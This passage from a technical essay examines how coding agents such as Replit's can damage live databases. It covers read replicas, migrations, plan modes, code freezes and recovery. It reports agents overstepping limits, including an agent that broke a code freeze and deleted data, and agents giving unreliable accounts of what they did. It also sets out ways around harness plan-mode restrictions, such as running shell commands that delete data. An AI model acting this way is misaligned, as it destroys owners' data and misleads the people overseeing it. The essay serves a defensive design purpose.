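The best practical objection to keeping an agent away from real data is that some faults appear only there. The shop's order page might work for every invented customer but crash for a real one who registered before the form required a city. An agent that sees only test records will report that the page works. The frustrated owner then has a strong motive to give the agent the production password. A separation that is too strict to work with could therefore cause the breach of premise 2 that it was meant to prevent.

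Replit responded about seven months after the beta by letting the agent view and query the production database in read-only mode, according to its release notes of February 13, 2026. The agent uses a read replica, a copy of the database that it can query but not change. The copy is continuously updated from the production database and sends no changes back. The agent can retrieve a real customer's record with a SELECT statement, which reads rows, but the server rejects a DELETE.

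The replica rejects every statement that would write, however the agent phrases it, so unlike a filter it does not have to recognise dangerous wording. PostgreSQL's simplest read-only setting makes new transactions read-only by default, but the same session can switch it off. A session on a PostgreSQL replica has no such option. Premise 2 therefore still holds when the agent has this access, because it excludes only credentials that can write.

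With the replica, the agent can find the customer whose city is missing, add an invented customer with the same gap to the development database, reproduce the crash there and correct the code. The owner then publishes the correction. Replit has since built a monitoring service on this access. Its announcement of April 29, 2026, reposted on the API Evangelist blog, says the agent can search an app's logs and production database for the cause of a failure (Replit, 2026). The announcement addresses customers whose users had until then been the first to notice an outage. In the version Replit's changelog introduced that week, the owner presses a button, and the agent reviews the affected period in the background and proposes a fix.

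The replica answers most of the objection, but some problems remain. Recent changes can take a moment to reach the copy, so an agent investigating an order placed seconds ago may wrongly conclude that the app never saved it. Replit offers this access for most apps, not all. Faults that occur while the app is writing data, such as when two customers buy the last item at the same moment, are harder to study on a read-only copy. Separation also does nothing to keep real people's records private, because the agent can still read them.

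The biggest gap is that the agent cannot repair production data itself. If a bug has stored the wrong price on 200 live orders, the agent can find them through the replica and draft a statement that corrects them, but the owner has to switch on editing and run it. This adds a real check if the owner understands the statement. But an owner who cannot read SQL and runs whatever the agent drafted is using the production credential on the agent's behalf, contrary to premise 3, and a missing WHERE clause would do the same damage as if the agent had held the password.

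In October 2026 Replit made it possible for an agent's fixes to go live without the owner's review. Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, describes a Monitoring Agent that investigates problems in a published app, attempts a fix and validates it. By default the owner reviews and publishes each fix, but an experimental setting called Auto-republish publishes validated fixes automatically. With that setting on, the agent still has no production password, but code it wrote runs without any person's approval inside an app that has one.

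## Publishing: how development changes still reach live data

The agent's work has to reach production before anyone can use the app. On Replit, this happens through publishing, the company's word for deployment. Publishing deliberately breaks premise 3 of the separation argument, because Replit puts the tables the agent designed and the code it wrote into production, where the code uses a credential that the agent never holds.

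Publishing carries over the schema and the code, but usually not the rows. The first time an owner publishes, Replit can fill the new production database with the development data. Replit's *Development and production databases* warns that this data may include test accounts and sample records. Later publishes don't copy rows. In *Database Sync after deployment*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user was worried that data meant for production seemed to be missing. Another participant explained that changing a quantity from 10 to 5 in development leaves the live quantity at 10.

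### From the Publish button to the live database

The Publish button starts five stages, which Replit's *After you publish* lists as provision, security scan, build, bundle and promote. They usually take a minute or two. If the development schema has changed since the last time, the owner also has to deal with a migration, a set of statements that changes the production schema to match:

1. Replit compares the schemas of the two databases.
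2. An adapted version of drizzle-kit, the Drizzle library's command-line tool, generates the SQL statements that would turn the production schema into the development one.
3. Replit tests the statements on a temporary copy of the production database and flags changes that could remove data.
4. The owner can open a publish preview, which runs the new version of the app on the migrated copy.
5. The owner approves, and Replit applies the statements to the real production database.

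In its answers to common database problems, Replit writes that migrations run "automatically during build" and does not mention approval. The two descriptions are compatible if the owner approves the statements first and the build then runs them. The app may go offline briefly because the old code and the new schema can conflict. For instance, if a column has been renamed, the old code will still use the old name.

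The push command that Lemkin's agent named in its confession also generates SQL from a comparison but, according to Drizzle, applies it in the same operation. Replit's publishing step puts a test copy, a warning and a person between generating the SQL and applying it.

The comparison covers tables, columns, indexes, constraints, views and row-level security policies. Publishing does not carry over functions, triggers or permission grants, so a safeguard that works in development can be missing in production. Suppose the agent adds a trigger, a routine that the database runs automatically, to save a copy of every customer record the app deletes. The trigger works when the owner tests it in development, but the published app deletes customer records without saving copies.

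### Why the agent does not write the migration

Replit chose to generate these statements through a deterministic comparison instead of asking the agent to write them. The same two schemas and the same answers from the owner always produce the same statements. *Looking at How Replit Agent Handles Databases* (Harrison, 2024) had covered ways of getting the agent to handle migrations. According to Plushcap, the company aims to automate migrations with as little work for the user as possible. Developers can change the development database freely, and Replit works out the necessary changes to the live database only when they publish. The method also works for any programming language, because it compares databases and doesn't need to understand the app's code.

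Comparing the two schemas can also be safer than replaying the agent's steps. In the shop example, the agent dropped the development customers table in order to rebuild it with a phone number. If the agent finishes before the owner publishes, the comparison finds only the new column and generates one statement to add it, so the live customer records are kept. A migration that replayed the agent's steps would drop the live table as well. If the owner publishes before the agent has rebuilt the table, the comparison does generate `DROP TABLE customers`, and whether the live data survives depends on the warning and the owner's answer.

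A migration written by an agent could contain any SQL, including a DELETE that nobody asked for. In *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, a forum user describes what may be an example. The agent reported that documents, chats and prompts had all disappeared during a migration it had run. But it had just created another database for the user, so it may have been looking at a new, empty one. As with Lemkin's agent, its account of the cause is poor evidence.

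Because the comparison uses only the two end states, it leaves out what the agent did in between and why. For some changes, that information determines whether the data survives.

### One rename and 500 phone numbers

Suppose the shop now has 500 customers, all with a number in a column called `phone`. In development, the agent renames the column `mobile`. When the owner publishes, the production table has the columns id, name, city and phone, and the development table has id, name, city and mobile. Two different migrations would turn the first into the second. This is one:

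```sql
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN mobile text;
```

And this is the other:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;
```

Both migrations leave the table with the same four columns and the same 500 customers. The second leaves 500 phone numbers in `mobile`, while the first leaves none. In the first, the server deleted the old column and its data, then added an empty column. Even a careful comparison of the schemas can't show which migration is right, because neither schema contains that information.

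The tool therefore has to prompt the user to confirm whether a change is a rename. Drizzle gives renames as its example of a case that drizzle-kit cannot resolve automatically. Replit tells owners to confirm the rename when the Publish pane prompts them, because otherwise the data is dropped. Other database hosts have had the same problem. PlanetScale's *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes* announced a warning about dropped columns and tables, and cited renames as the inspiration.

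An owner who misses the question may still notice the warning. Drizzle-kit's code for PostgreSQL, reproduced by Supermodel Tools, counts the rows in a table before dropping the table or one of its columns, and prompts for approval if there are any. In this example the count would be 500 even if nobody had ever entered a phone number, because the tool counts customers, not the values filled in for that column. A large count is still a reason to look more closely.

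Confirming a rename can also be wrong. If the agent had deleted an old `fax` column and added an unrelated `mobile` column, an owner who confirmed a rename would fill the new column with fax numbers. No data would be lost, but the shop would start sending its text messages to those fax numbers.

### Required columns and changed types

Some migrations fail on live data even though they worked in development. Say the agent adds an email address that every customer must have:

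```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN email text NOT NULL;
```

Adding the required email column succeeds if the development table is empty. In production, the 500 existing customers have no email address on record, so PostgreSQL returns an error and leaves the table unchanged. The test on a copy of production should reveal this before the owner is asked to approve anything. The owner then has to decide what to put in the email column for existing customers. Prisma, which makes a competing migration tool, works through the same problem with a required display name and fills in the old rows as part of the migration. The quick fix is to set a default such as an empty string, which lets the migration run but leaves all 500 customers with a blank email address.

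Drizzle-kit's code for libSQL, a relative of the small database system SQLite, takes a more drastic approach. According to the copy at Supermodel Tools, it prepares a warning with the number of rows and a statement that deletes all of them so that the new column can be added. This code doesn't apply to Replit's databases, which run PostgreSQL, but it illustrates the general danger that a tool designed only to produce the right schema can do so by emptying the table.

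Changing a column's type can fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent changes a phone number column from text to an integer type. If 499 customers have entered only digits and one has entered "ask for Ben", PostgreSQL cannot convert that one value, so it rejects the whole statement and leaves all 500 values unchanged.

The outcome is worse if somebody corrects the odd entry and publishes again. The conversion then succeeds, and every British customer's number loses its first digit. For example, 01134960018 becomes 1134960018, because whole numbers have no leading zeros. Replit lists type changes among those that need care because they can fail, but this one loses data when it succeeds. A warning about dropped columns would not catch the problem, since the change removes no column or row, but someone who opened a customer's page in the preview might notice it.

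### Changes that must also rewrite rows

Many ordinary schema changes require a decision about what to do with existing data, which comparing schemas cannot determine. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a Replit user wanted to turn a text field into an enum, a type that allows only a fixed list of values. Normally he would have written a script to change the type and the data together, and run it when the new code was released. He could find no way to do this on Replit. He saw only a publish button that would apply the schema change even if it broke the data, and he was fairly sure it would.

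Suppose the field holds the status of an order, and the new list is "pending", "shipped" and "cancelled". Some old orders have "sent" instead. Somebody has to decide that "sent" means "shipped" and run this before the type changes:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE status = 'sent';
```

Without that step, PostgreSQL would refuse to convert the column, so the user was more likely to get a failed release than corrupted data. He still had no supported way to make the change. Makerkit's *Database Migrations*, a guide for Drizzle users, describes the usual solution, which is to add a second column, copy the converted values into it, drop the original and rename the new column to match. The developer writes the copying step by hand.

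Owners on Replit can run that step in several ways, each with a drawback. They can change the production data themselves in the SQL console, but Replit describes running migration SQL by hand as an unsupported flow with limited support. They can also put the statement in the app's start-up script. Another user in the same thread ran whole migrations this way each time the published app started, and had set Replit to ignore database changes. Production lacked 13 of the 84 tables in his development database, and he intended his script to create them. Replit's dialog about the differences appeared anyway. He could not tell whether clicking "Submit" would change the production database, and he had written to Replit but had not heard back.

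The easiest way to update live data is to give the agent the production connection string. The agent designed the new column and can write the UPDATE statement in seconds, and according to Replit the string works from any PostgreSQL-compatible client. Forum users recommend similar shortcuts. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user reported that having the agent write a script to push development data to production worked, at least on the older Neon databases. Giving the agent this access is the quickest option for an owner who cannot write SQL, but it makes premise 2 false.

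The access also lasts longer than the task. The password stays valid until the owner generates a new one, which Replit allows only from a web browser and when no deployment is in progress. If the app is live, its latest build must also have succeeded. The app may then be briefly unavailable while Replit redeploys it, so an owner who pasted the string into a conversation to fix one column has good reason to delay changing the password.

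Better migration tools would remove some of the temptation. In *Rethinking Database Migrations*, a post on Prisma's blog, Hartington (2026) argues that migrations need stronger safeguards now that AI tools generate and run them. In the design he describes, each migration records the schema it expects to find and the schema it should produce, and checks run before and after each operation. If the database is not in the expected state, the migration stops before changing anything. This would prevent many migrations from failing halfway through, though the post promotes Prisma's own product. The schema check can also miss data loss, as Replit's comparison can. Dropping `phone` and adding `mobile` produces the expected schema but deletes the phone numbers. To catch the loss, somebody would have to write a check that counts the phone numbers before and after.

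### Agent-written code with the production password

The agent's code is the other route to live data, and it needs no migration. Once the owner publishes the app, the code runs with the production value of `DATABASE_URL` and can do anything the app's database account has permission to do.

Suppose the agent is tired of test data getting in a mess (or, less fancifully, the owner has complained about it), and it adds two lines to the script that runs when the app starts:

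```js
await db.delete(customers);
await db.insert(customers).values(sampleCustomers);
```

Resetting the customer data at startup is useful in development, because every restart brings back the same three invented customers. After publishing, the app's first start deletes 500 real customer records and inserts the three invented ones. The agent never connected to production and may have finished its session days earlier. The schema is unchanged, so the Publish pane shows no migration and no data loss warning. If the owner restores the database but leaves the code as it is, the next restart deletes everything again.

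A faulty bulk update can take longer to do harm. An agent might write an admin page with a button that marks an order as shipped, but fail to limit the update to that order. Publishing the page does no damage, but the first time a staff member presses the button, it will mark every order in the shop as shipped.

These examples are hypothetical, but one of the mistakes is common enough that toolmakers guard against it. Biome's *noDrizzleDeleteWithoutWhere (JavaScript)* describes an automatic code check that reports an error whenever a program calls Drizzle's delete function without a condition. The check would catch the start-up script above before anyone ran it, but not the same deletion written as plain SQL or with a condition that matches every row. It works only in projects that use Biome.

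Here is how the checks would deal with three of the faults described so far:

| Fault | Warning in the Publish pane | Publish preview | Biome's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename treated as a drop | Yes | If the tester looks for a phone number | No |
| Start-up script deletes all customers | No | If the tester looks for a real customer | Yes |
| Button marks every order as shipped | No | Only if the tester presses it and checks other orders | No |

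The preview is the most useful of these because it runs the program on real records without endangering them. But it is optional, and Replit instructs owners to create one after it has validated their migration, so an owner who has changed only code may never think to do so. A short test also won't reveal a fault in a job that runs once a month. Replit's security scan may not flag an app that uses its own password to delete its own records, because that is not obviously a security problem.

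The program can also check where it is running. Published apps on Replit have a variable called `REPLIT_DEPLOYMENT` set to 1, so a start-up script can skip the sample data when it finds that value. The check is good practice and takes one line, but it is a weaker protection than withholding a password because it depends on the agent writing it.

### Approval by someone who cannot read SQL

Replit's last safeguard for schema changes is the owner's approval, but many of its customers cannot read the statements they are approving. Approval protects data only if the owner refuses harmful migrations more often than harmless ones, so an owner who approves everything provides no protection.

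Plain wording helps users spot harmful changes before they publish. The user who started the thread *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer* found that publishing would drop a column called `idempotency_key` from three tables, one of which had "30 items" next to it. The user recognised the name of the column, which prevented duplicate transactions, and refused to publish. They wrote to Replit's support team and were still waiting on the ninth day. According to the user, the columns existed in development, but Replit was comparing production with an outdated copy of the schema. If so, the comparison was deterministic but gave the wrong result because one of its inputs was wrong, and the user prevented the loss by refusing to publish.

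That user knew what the column was for. An owner who has left all the naming to the agent may not know that a column called `phone` ever existed, let alone whether `mobile` is its replacement. The owner would naturally ask the agent, which can often answer because it made the change, but its answer is not an independent check. The confused agent in *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, for example, could have given a confident but wrong explanation of a migration.

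A safety check that blocks publishing can also lead people to take greater risks to get past it. In *Failed to check for database diff*, a user could not publish because the database comparison kept crashing. Guessing that the number of tables was the cause, the user deleted 363 of the 993 tables in the production database, after judging by hand that each was unused. The user later restored most of them, but neither step fixed the problem.

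An owner who cannot read SQL can help most reliably by testing the result. They can open the preview, look up a few real customers and orders, compare them with the live app, and try whatever the agent has just changed. A shopkeeper would notice missing phone numbers as easily as a database engineer, and perhaps more easily, because the shopkeeper knows what Ben Okafor's record should contain. Replit's approval step would be more useful if it required this test for every migration that Replit flags as a possible loss of data, instead of leaving the test optional.

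## Planning-only modes and code freezes

After publishing a version that works, an owner may want to leave the app unchanged for a while. A shop preparing for its busiest weekend might declare a code freeze from Thursday to Monday. The app still saves orders, but until Monday nobody may edit its code, alter its schema or publish a new version. Human developers will mostly respect an announcement, but the owner has to decide how to enforce the freeze on a coding agent.

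### Three ways to impose a freeze

The easiest way to impose a code freeze is to tell the agent, either in the conversation or in a file such as `replit.md`. Lemkin did this in July 2025, but the agent repeatedly broke the freeze. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier that reviews the agent's actions will block a push even where its default rules would allow one. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, so the protection can disappear when the harness summarises older messages. For "a hard guarantee", Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that makes the harness refuse a given tool or command in every mode.

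Removing the agent's editing tools works even if the model ignores every instruction. The harness either leaves these tools off the list it sends to the model or blocks any call to them. This restricts only the sessions that the harness controls, so a teammate or an agent running elsewhere can still make changes.

The owner can also revoke the credentials or publishing rights that a change would need. The database server or hosting service then refuses the change, whoever requests it. On Replit, the agent already has no credential that can write to production, so the main thing left to freeze is publishing. Replit gives Enterprise customers settings that control how their teams publish. A sole owner can leave the Publish button alone, but also has to close two other routes. One is Auto-republish, the experimental setting for the Monitoring Agent's fixes. The other is publishing through AI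 tools on the user's own computer. According to Releasebot, Replit has let these tools update and publish apps since September 11, 2026, through a connection the user sets up.

Revoking the right to publish also blocks the people who would repair a fault. If the shop's checkout breaks on Saturday, someone must be able to restore that right so that a fix can go live.

### Replit's Plan mode, from promise to release

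In his reply of July 20, 2025, Masad promised a "planning/chat-only mode so you can strategize without risking your codebase". Sawers (2025), in *From vibe coding to vibe planning*, described the promise as part of a trend. Anthropic had added a plan mode to Claude Code the month before, and the coding assistant Continue.dev had just launched one.

Replit announced Plan mode in its release notes of September 5, 2025, and renamed the agent's ordinary way of working Build mode. In Plan mode the agent could inspect the project, search documentation, answer questions and propose a list of tasks, but it could not change the project's code or data. Replit's *Plan Mode* sets out how a plan became a build:

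1. The user chose Plan from a menu beside the chat box and described the goal.
2. The agent produced an ordered list of tasks.
3. The user asked for changes to the list, or clicked "Start building" to approve it.
4. The click switched the agent to Build mode, and it began work on the tasks.

The button was an improvement over having the agent infer from the user's wording whether it had permission to start. Sawers (2025), in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, quotes a user who had often asked how something could be done, only for the agent to build it. Another user had worked around the problem by asking for the plan as a text file. The agent then almost always wrote the file and changed nothing else.

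By October 2026 a Plan toggle had replaced the menu. According to Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode*, the user could approve a plan with "Build here", which carried it out in the current session, or "Build in background", which ran it as a separate task. Changes from a background task waited for the user's review unless the user had chosen to apply them automatically.

### Planning without a separate mode

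Replit rewrote that guide in November 2026 and now describes planning as something the user requests in plain language, "without a separate mode". The agent can also propose a plan unprompted, and users can type `/plan` as a shortcut. Users who want only a plan should say so.

In the same month, Replit's separate guide to Plan mode still described the toggle. The plain-language description is the current one, because it replaced the instructions for the toggle. However, Replit's release notes up to November 13 do not announce the toggle's removal, so some users may still have it.

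It is unclear whether anything other than the model's compliance stops it from writing while it plans. In October, Replit listed the code changes possible in Plan mode as "None—read-only", but an instruction to the model may have been the only thing preventing changes. Replit's planning guides do not mention removed tools, a read-only copy of the files or any other mechanism.

In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user named Steve reported asking the agent whether Plan mode was 100% guaranteed to leave his files alone. The agent said it was not, and that safety depended on his review of the plan rather than on a technical restriction. Steve concluded that the mode was too dangerous to use. The agent's answer is weak evidence, because the agent also told him that planning was free, when Replit charges for all work in Plan mode.

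The November description gives the owner less to rely on. If users have to tell the model not to implement anything, the only restraint Replit describes is that the model follows the instruction. Replit may still block writes, but an owner planning a freeze cannot count on a block that Replit does not document.

### How other tools restrict a planning agent

Other companies explain their restrictions in more detail. The table compares the default planning modes of the open-source coding agent OpenCode, Claude Code, and CoCo Desktop, a coding tool from the data company Snowflake. The details come from Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, Anthropic, and Learn OpenCode's *Plan vs Build*, a tutorial that reproduces the permission settings from OpenCode's source code.

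| While planning | Edits source files | Runs shell commands | Changes a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | No | Yes | Yes, through the shell |
| Claude Code | Not until the user approves the plan | Read-only ones; a classifier or the user must approve others | Only through an approved command |
| CoCo Desktop | No | Read-only ones | No |

OpenCode's settings stop the planning agent from editing any file except its own plans. Suppose the shop's owner asks it how best to rename the `phone` column. The harness would refuse a request to edit `schema.js`, but it would run both of these commands:

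```
sed -i 's/phone/mobile/g' schema.js
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DELETE FROM customers;"
```

The first command replaces every "phone" in the file with "mobile", the kind of edit the harness would have refused. The second empties the customers table without touching a file. OpenCode also gives the model a planning prompt, which makes such commands less likely, but an agent that is trying to obey can still do damage. It might run the project's tests to see whether the current code works, and many test scripts begin by clearing the tables.

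OpenCode's developers evidently know that blocking edits alone doesn't make an agent read-only. Their example of a read-only code reviewer in *Agents* denies the agent both editing and the shell, and an earlier version of their planning agent also had no shell access. Allowing the shell lets the planner read the project's history and run its tests, but the mode is no longer read-only.

Claude Code's plan mode leaves the shell available, and by default a classifier reviews the agent's commands. If the classifier is unavailable, or the user has turned it off for planning, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. Plan mode is a setting in the harness, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, asking the model to change it has no effect. However, if someone starts an interactive terminal session in a way that makes "bypass permissions" available, neither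 the block on edits nor the review of commands applies during planning, which leaves plan mode as little more than an instruction to the model.

Snowflake's mode is the strictest of the three. It allows only read-only SQL statements, such as SELECT and DESCRIBE, and read-only shell commands. Its protection still depends on how carefully the tool inspects each command. For example, Snowflake lists `find`, which normally searches for files, as a permitted command. A tool that checked only the first word would also allow `find . -delete`, which deletes everything in the current folder.

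Mistral, a French AI company, publishes a recipe for a planning agent that combines several of these measures. It tells the model not to modify files, removes the two editing tools, and has the harness ask the user before running any shell command that is not read-only. The instruction prevents most unwanted attempts, and the other measures stop many of the rest.

### Lemkin's objection

Lemkin complained in July 2025 that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit. A planning mode does not solve this problem, because a freeze is meant to bind everyone until it ends, while a planning mode restricts one agent in one conversation for as long as the user leaves it on. For example, a background task that the owner approved on Wednesday, with its changes set to apply automatically, could alter the project on Friday while the owner was discussing something else in Plan mode. Users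 can also leave the mode by accident. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab normally switches to another mode, but Anthropic warns that the same keys approve a plan when the agent has presented one for approval.

A planning mode removes the main reason to give an agent write access during a freeze. Lemkin kept talking to the agent during his freeze, and it was able to write the whole time. During a freeze, an owner mostly wants to ask the agent questions, such as why a page is slow, what the next release should contain, or how long a feature would take. If an agent without write access can answer them, the freeze no longer depends on how the agent interprets a question.

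This is a good reply for tools whose harness blocks writes, as Snowflake's documentation describes. It was reasonable for Replit in September 2025, when building at least required a click, but it is weaker now. An owner who types "plan this, but don't implement it" is relying on the model to obey, much as Lemkin was when he wrote his rules in `replit.md`. The models have improved since then, and the owner risks much less because a breach would now damage the development copy rather than the live records. But Lemkin's point about enforcement still applies, and an owner who needs a real freeze on Replit should stop publishing.

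### What planning adds to separate databases

When live data is in a separate database, the simplest benefit of planning is that the owner doesn't have to undo unwanted changes to the code and test records. The user who started the forum thread *Plan Mode is 3 months old* wondered whether this was worth a separate step, since Build mode might go through much the same reasoning anyway. Others in the thread disagreed strongly. One pointed out that Plan mode was also for debugging and testing, and suggested asking the agent to study the error messages and the code, then questioning its proposed fix a few times before letting it build.

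Planning can also help stop harmful changes from reaching production through publishing, a risk that remains even with separate databases. Replit's comparison of the two schemas cannot distinguish a renamed column from a deleted one, but a plan can state which is intended. If the agent writes "rename `phone` to `mobile` and keep the existing numbers", the owner knows how to answer the Publish pane's prompt about a rename. If it writes "drop the customers table and build it again", the owner can object before the agent acts. Replit advises users to state what should remain unchanged when they ask for a plan, and to check the plan's risks before approving it. For an owner who cannot read SQL, a plan in ordinary English may be the only description of a migration that they can judge.

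The protection ends when the owner approves the plan. Suppose the third item on a list of eight is "reset the sample customers whenever the app starts, so that the demo stays tidy". This is sensible in development, and an owner thinking about the demo may well approve it. The agent then writes the start-up script described earlier, which deletes the real customers' records after the app is published. Even an enforced planning mode would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent followed the approved plan exactly.

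Plans also leave out details. A user who reads "Add a phone number to each customer" cannot tell whether the agent will add a column or rebuild the table. The agent may also depart from the plan once it starts building. In Claude Code, the user can approve a plan and still review every edit separately. Replit tells users to test the finished change and compare it with the agreed plan. This is more practical for an owner who does not read code, provided they do it before publishing.

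## Restoring what was deleted

Keeping an agent away from the live database prevents some deletions, but an app on Replit also needs a way to recover deleted data without losing too much else. A bad migration or a faulty start-up script can still empty a live table after the owner publishes. Nobody has to foresee the cause for recovery to work. For example, a restore returns 500 deleted phone numbers whether a migration, the app's code or the owner's typing mistake removed them.

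### Checkpoints, point-in-time restores and backups

In November 2026 Replit offered three kinds of recovery:

| | Checkpoint rollback | Point-in-time restore | Daily backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings back | Development database, files and the agent's memory | Production database | Production database |
| Reaches back to | Any checkpoint in the available history | Any second in the past 7 days, or up to 28 on higher plans | One moment a day for 7 days, or up to 28 on higher plans |
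| Discards | Development work since the checkpoint | Live changes since the chosen second | Live changes since the backup |
| On by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost | No separate charge | Storage, which grows with the window and the amount of change | Storage, which grows with the number of days kept |

Anyone who can edit a database can restore it. That means the owner and any collaborators with edit access for a personal app, and everyone above read-only access for a company workspace. A shop assistant with edit rights could therefore discard an afternoon's orders by restoring the database in an attempt to help.

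The agent creates checkpoints as it works, for example after finishing a feature or before trying to fix a serious fault. According to Replit's August 2026 guide to checkpoints, restoring the database is optional in a rollback, but according to its newer guide to data recovery, a rollback always restores the development database along with the files. The confirmation dialog is worth reading because it lists what will change. A user who goes back too far can roll forward to a later checkpoint if they have made no changes since the rollback.

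A checkpoint rollback no longer affects the production database. Lemkin recovered his live records with a rollback in July 2025 only because they were in the same database as his test data. Today a rollback would restore the test data and leave the live tables empty. An owner who remembers his story could easily try a rollback first and lose some development work as well. The restriction is still sensible, because without it, undoing a bad page design could also undo customers' orders.

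Publishing after a rollback can still damage live data. Suppose the shop's owner publishes a new `mobile` column on Monday and customers start filling it in. On Tuesday the owner dislikes an unrelated change and rolls back to Sunday's checkpoint, when the development database did not yet have the column. At the next publish, Replit will compare the two databases, find that production has a column development lacks, and generate a statement to drop it. The Publish pane should warn about the loss, but an owner who considers rollbacks safe may not expect to lose data.

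Replit turns on point-in-time restore when it creates a production database. Owners can shorten the restore window to as little as six hours or turn the feature off, and downgrading to the Core plan cuts any longer window to seven days. Replit later added daily backups, according to its release notes *September 4, 2026* (2026), for owners who choose a retention period in the database settings. It takes the backup near midnight and skips it if the database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without access. A short restore window combined with daily backups usually costs less than a long window but allows less precise restores, since a backup from midnight contains nothing from the following morning.

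### How a checkpoint avoids copying the disk

*Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, describes near-instant copies of a project's files and databases that keep their earlier versions. The system uses copy-on-write, in which two versions share the same stored data, and when one changes, the system writes a new copy of only the part that changed. This avoids duplicating the whole project for each checkpoint, which would be slow and expensive.

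Replit gives each project a virtual disk and divides it into 16 MiB chunks, which it keeps in Google's cloud storage. According to an earlier post by Replit about this design, every chunk has its own ID, and a list called a manifest records which chunks make up the disk. Stored chunks are immutable, so when a program changes data in one, Replit saves the result as a new chunk with a new ID.

A disk of 10 GiB holds 10,240 MiB, so it has 10,240 ÷ 16 = 640 chunks. Here is what happens when the agent empties a table of test customers and the user rolls back:

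1. Before the agent starts, a checkpoint copies the manifest, a list of 640 entries. At 16 bytes per ID, the IDs take up 10 KiB, about a millionth of the disk's size.
2. The agent empties the table. Suppose this changes three chunks. Replit stores three new ones, and the current manifest now lists 637 old chunks and three new ones. The checkpoint's manifest still lists the original 640.
3. The user rolls back, and Replit makes the checkpoint's manifest the current one. The test customers reappear, although nobody has copied any of their records.

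Two full copies of the disk would take 1,280 chunks, but these two versions need only 643. A clean-up program later deletes any chunk that no manifest lists.

Replit has to save the manifest at the right moment, or it might preserve a disk halfway through a change. When its engineers tested the storage by dropping network connections at random, they corrupted disks within seconds. They solved this by detecting when the filesystem finishes a transaction and saving only then. Replit also thins out older snapshots so that a project's history does not grow without limit.

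Because the chunks are large, changing 4 KB can force the system to write a whole 16 MB object, as Freedman (2025) notes in *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*. He works for Tiger Data, which sells storage that uses 4 KB blocks, but the arithmetic follows from Replit's own description. The design suits a development project better than a busy shop's database, where customers constantly change small records scattered across the disk.

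### Neon's database branches

Before the July 2025 deletion, Replit's App History used a different method for the database. Soto explained in May 2025 that each checkpoint corresponded to a Neon branch, which is a writable copy of the database as it stood at a given moment. To preview a checkpoint from three days earlier, Replit created a Neon branch at that timestamp, connected a temporary copy of the app to it and loaded the matching version of the code. If the user then rolled back, the branch replaced the current database.

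A branch is also copy-on-write. According to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, it starts as a pointer to the parent database and stores only the pages (the small blocks in which PostgreSQL keeps its rows) that later change. Neon works inside the database's storage, while Replit's snapshot engine works on the disk underneath. Neon also keeps a continuous log of changes, so it can reconstruct the database at moments when nobody saved anything, whereas Replit's disk can return only to a moment for which a manifest exists. However, Replit's disk snapshots cover both the files and the database, which App History had to match up by timestamp.

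Production databases are still on Neon, which keeps a log that lets an owner restore to any second within the retention window. Neon deletes log records as they pass the retention limit, so an owner can't restore to a point before the window.

### A deletion at 14:05

Suppose the shop has taken 5,000 orders, numbered from 1. The agent has written a job to clear abandoned shopping baskets, and the owner has published it without noticing that it deletes from the wrong table. At 14:05 the job runs and deletes all 5,000 orders. The shop still looks normal and takes another 240 orders by 16:35. Then a customer phones about last week's delivery, and nobody can find the order.

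The owner opens the production database's settings and asks for a restore to 14:04. Assuming nobody ordered in that last minute, the result is:

| | At 16:35 | After a restore to 14:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders 1 to 5,000 | Missing | Recovered |
| Orders 5,001 to 5,240 | Present | Discarded |

The restore replaces the entire database, so it also discards every new account, address change and subscription cancellation since 14:04. Replit warns that this happens even if only one table is missing.

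The owner can save the 240 orders by copying them somewhere else before restoring. For most apps the agent can help, because it can read production through the read replica and draft the statements to put the orders back. The shop should stop taking orders first. Customers placed the 240 orders in 150 minutes, or 1.6 a minute, so another 20 minutes of selling while the owner prepares would put 32 more at risk. The owner should also publish a version without the faulty job, because a restore does not change the app's code.

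Putting the orders back involves one more trap. PostgreSQL usually numbers new rows from a counter, and the restore sets that counter back to 5,000 too. After the owner has re-entered orders 5,001 to 5,240 under their old numbers, the next customer's order will also try to be number 5,001, and the database will reject it. This statement moves the counter past them:

```sql
SELECT setval('orders_id_seq', 5240);
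```

An owner who cannot read SQL is unlikely to know about the counter. Restoring to a separate database would avoid most of this work. Databricks' *Point in time restore* describes this method, in which the service creates a new database from the chosen moment and leaves the live one running. The owner could then copy the 5,000 missing orders into the live database and keep the 240 new ones. Replit's guide describes only restores that replace the live data.

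### Why a restore goes only one way

After a restore, Replit lets the owner go back further but not forward again. If the owner enters 13:04 instead of 14:04, the database loses an extra hour of orders, and a second restore to 14:04 will not bring them back. The restored database starts a new history at 13:04, and the missing orders belong to the old one.

This limit comes from how Replit built the feature, since its supplier, Neon, can reverse a restore. According to Neon's *Instant restore*, Neon automatically saves the replaced data as a backup branch and lets customers query a past moment before restoring to it. Replit's restore dialog offers neither option. Replit says its support staff can retrieve data replaced by a daily backup, but it doesn't say the same of point-in-time restores. An owner should therefore copy the current data and double-check the timestamp before starting one.

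### If nobody notices for nine days

Suppose the customer phones nine days after the deletion instead of the same afternoon. With the default seven-day window, the owner can restore the database to no earlier than two days after the job ran, when the 5,000 orders were already missing. Seven days of daily backups would also all date from after the deletion. Lengthening the window at that point would not recover the orders, because Neon has already deleted the history.

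A 28-day window would include 14:04 on the day of the deletion. But a plain restore would erase nine days of newer sales to recover the older ones, so the owner would have to copy out far more than 240 orders before starting the restore. Backups kept for 28 days would include one from the midnight before the deletion, but neither it nor any later backup would contain that morning's orders.

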